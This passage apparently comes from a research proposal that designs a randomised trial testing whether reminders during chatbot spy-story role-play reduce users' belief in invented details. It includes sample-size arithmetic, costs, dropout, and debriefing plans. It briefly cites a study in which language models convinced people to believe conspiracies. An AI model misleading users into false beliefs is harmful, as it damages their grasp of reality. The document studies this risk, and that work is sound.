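| A reminder that only makes people suspicious | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
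| A reminder that helps people tell fact from fiction | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

Both reminders halve the errors, but the suspicious group is no better at telling true statements from invented ones and now rejects twice as many true statements. Suspicion may still help someone who is about to act on an invented claim.

Some people will accept none of the story details, and z has no finite value for 0%. The usual solution is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so that 0 out of 40 becomes 0.5 out of 41, or about 1.2%.

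The trial would also need a simple main outcome, such as whether a person says that one important invented detail is true. Suppose 20% of people with no cue make this mistake, and a reminder reduces that to 14%. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.86) ÷ (0.20 − 0.14)² ≈ 610

Here 1.96 is the value for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The middle part is the variation in the two groups' answers, and the last part is the square of the difference between the groups. Four groups would need about 2,440 people in total. If the researchers compared each of the three cues with no cue and corrected for the three comparisons, they would need about 815 people per group.

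A trial with 2,440 participants would be large, but not unreasonably so. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised experiment on chatbot use with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages. A trial of that size, split into four groups, could detect a fall from 20% to about 11%, but would probably miss a fall to 14%. Guingrich and Graziano paid each participant a base of $110, and paying 2,440 people at that rate would cost about $270,000. If 15% dropped out, as in their three-week study, the trial would need to start with about 2,870 people, and a larger share would probably drop out over six weeks of writing.

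The 20% error rate is a guess, and the sample size needed depends heavily on it. If a reminder halved the errors, from 20% to 10%, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect the change. If only 2% of people made the mistake without a reminder, detecting a fall to 1.4% would take about 7,300 per group. A small pilot without any cues should therefore first measure how common the mistake is.

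The researchers should also record how much people enjoyed the story and how long they kept writing. If a reminder made people quit in the second week, they would form fewer false beliefs simply because they did less role-play. To avoid counting that as a success, the researchers should try to test everyone they assigned to a group, including those who quit.

Afterwards, participants should learn which details were invented. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an earlier version of Costello and colleagues' work, describes a suitable procedure. People first read and acknowledged a written notice that the AI might have used false information. They then had a corrective conversation with a fresh copy of the model, which could read the whole earlier chat. Role-players could review their spy story in a similar way.

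For safety, the trial should leave out people with a history of psychosis or mania, so it couldn't show whether reminders help those at most risk. Laestadius points out that researchers would struggle to get ethical approval for experiments on people in crisis, and that the chatbot companies hold the most useful data. Ideally, the companies would share this data with outside researchers and commit in advance to publishing whatever the researchers find. They could also compare reminders across far more users than any university could recruit. But chat logs show only what people type, so even a company would have to ask its users, weeks later, whether they think the listening post was real.
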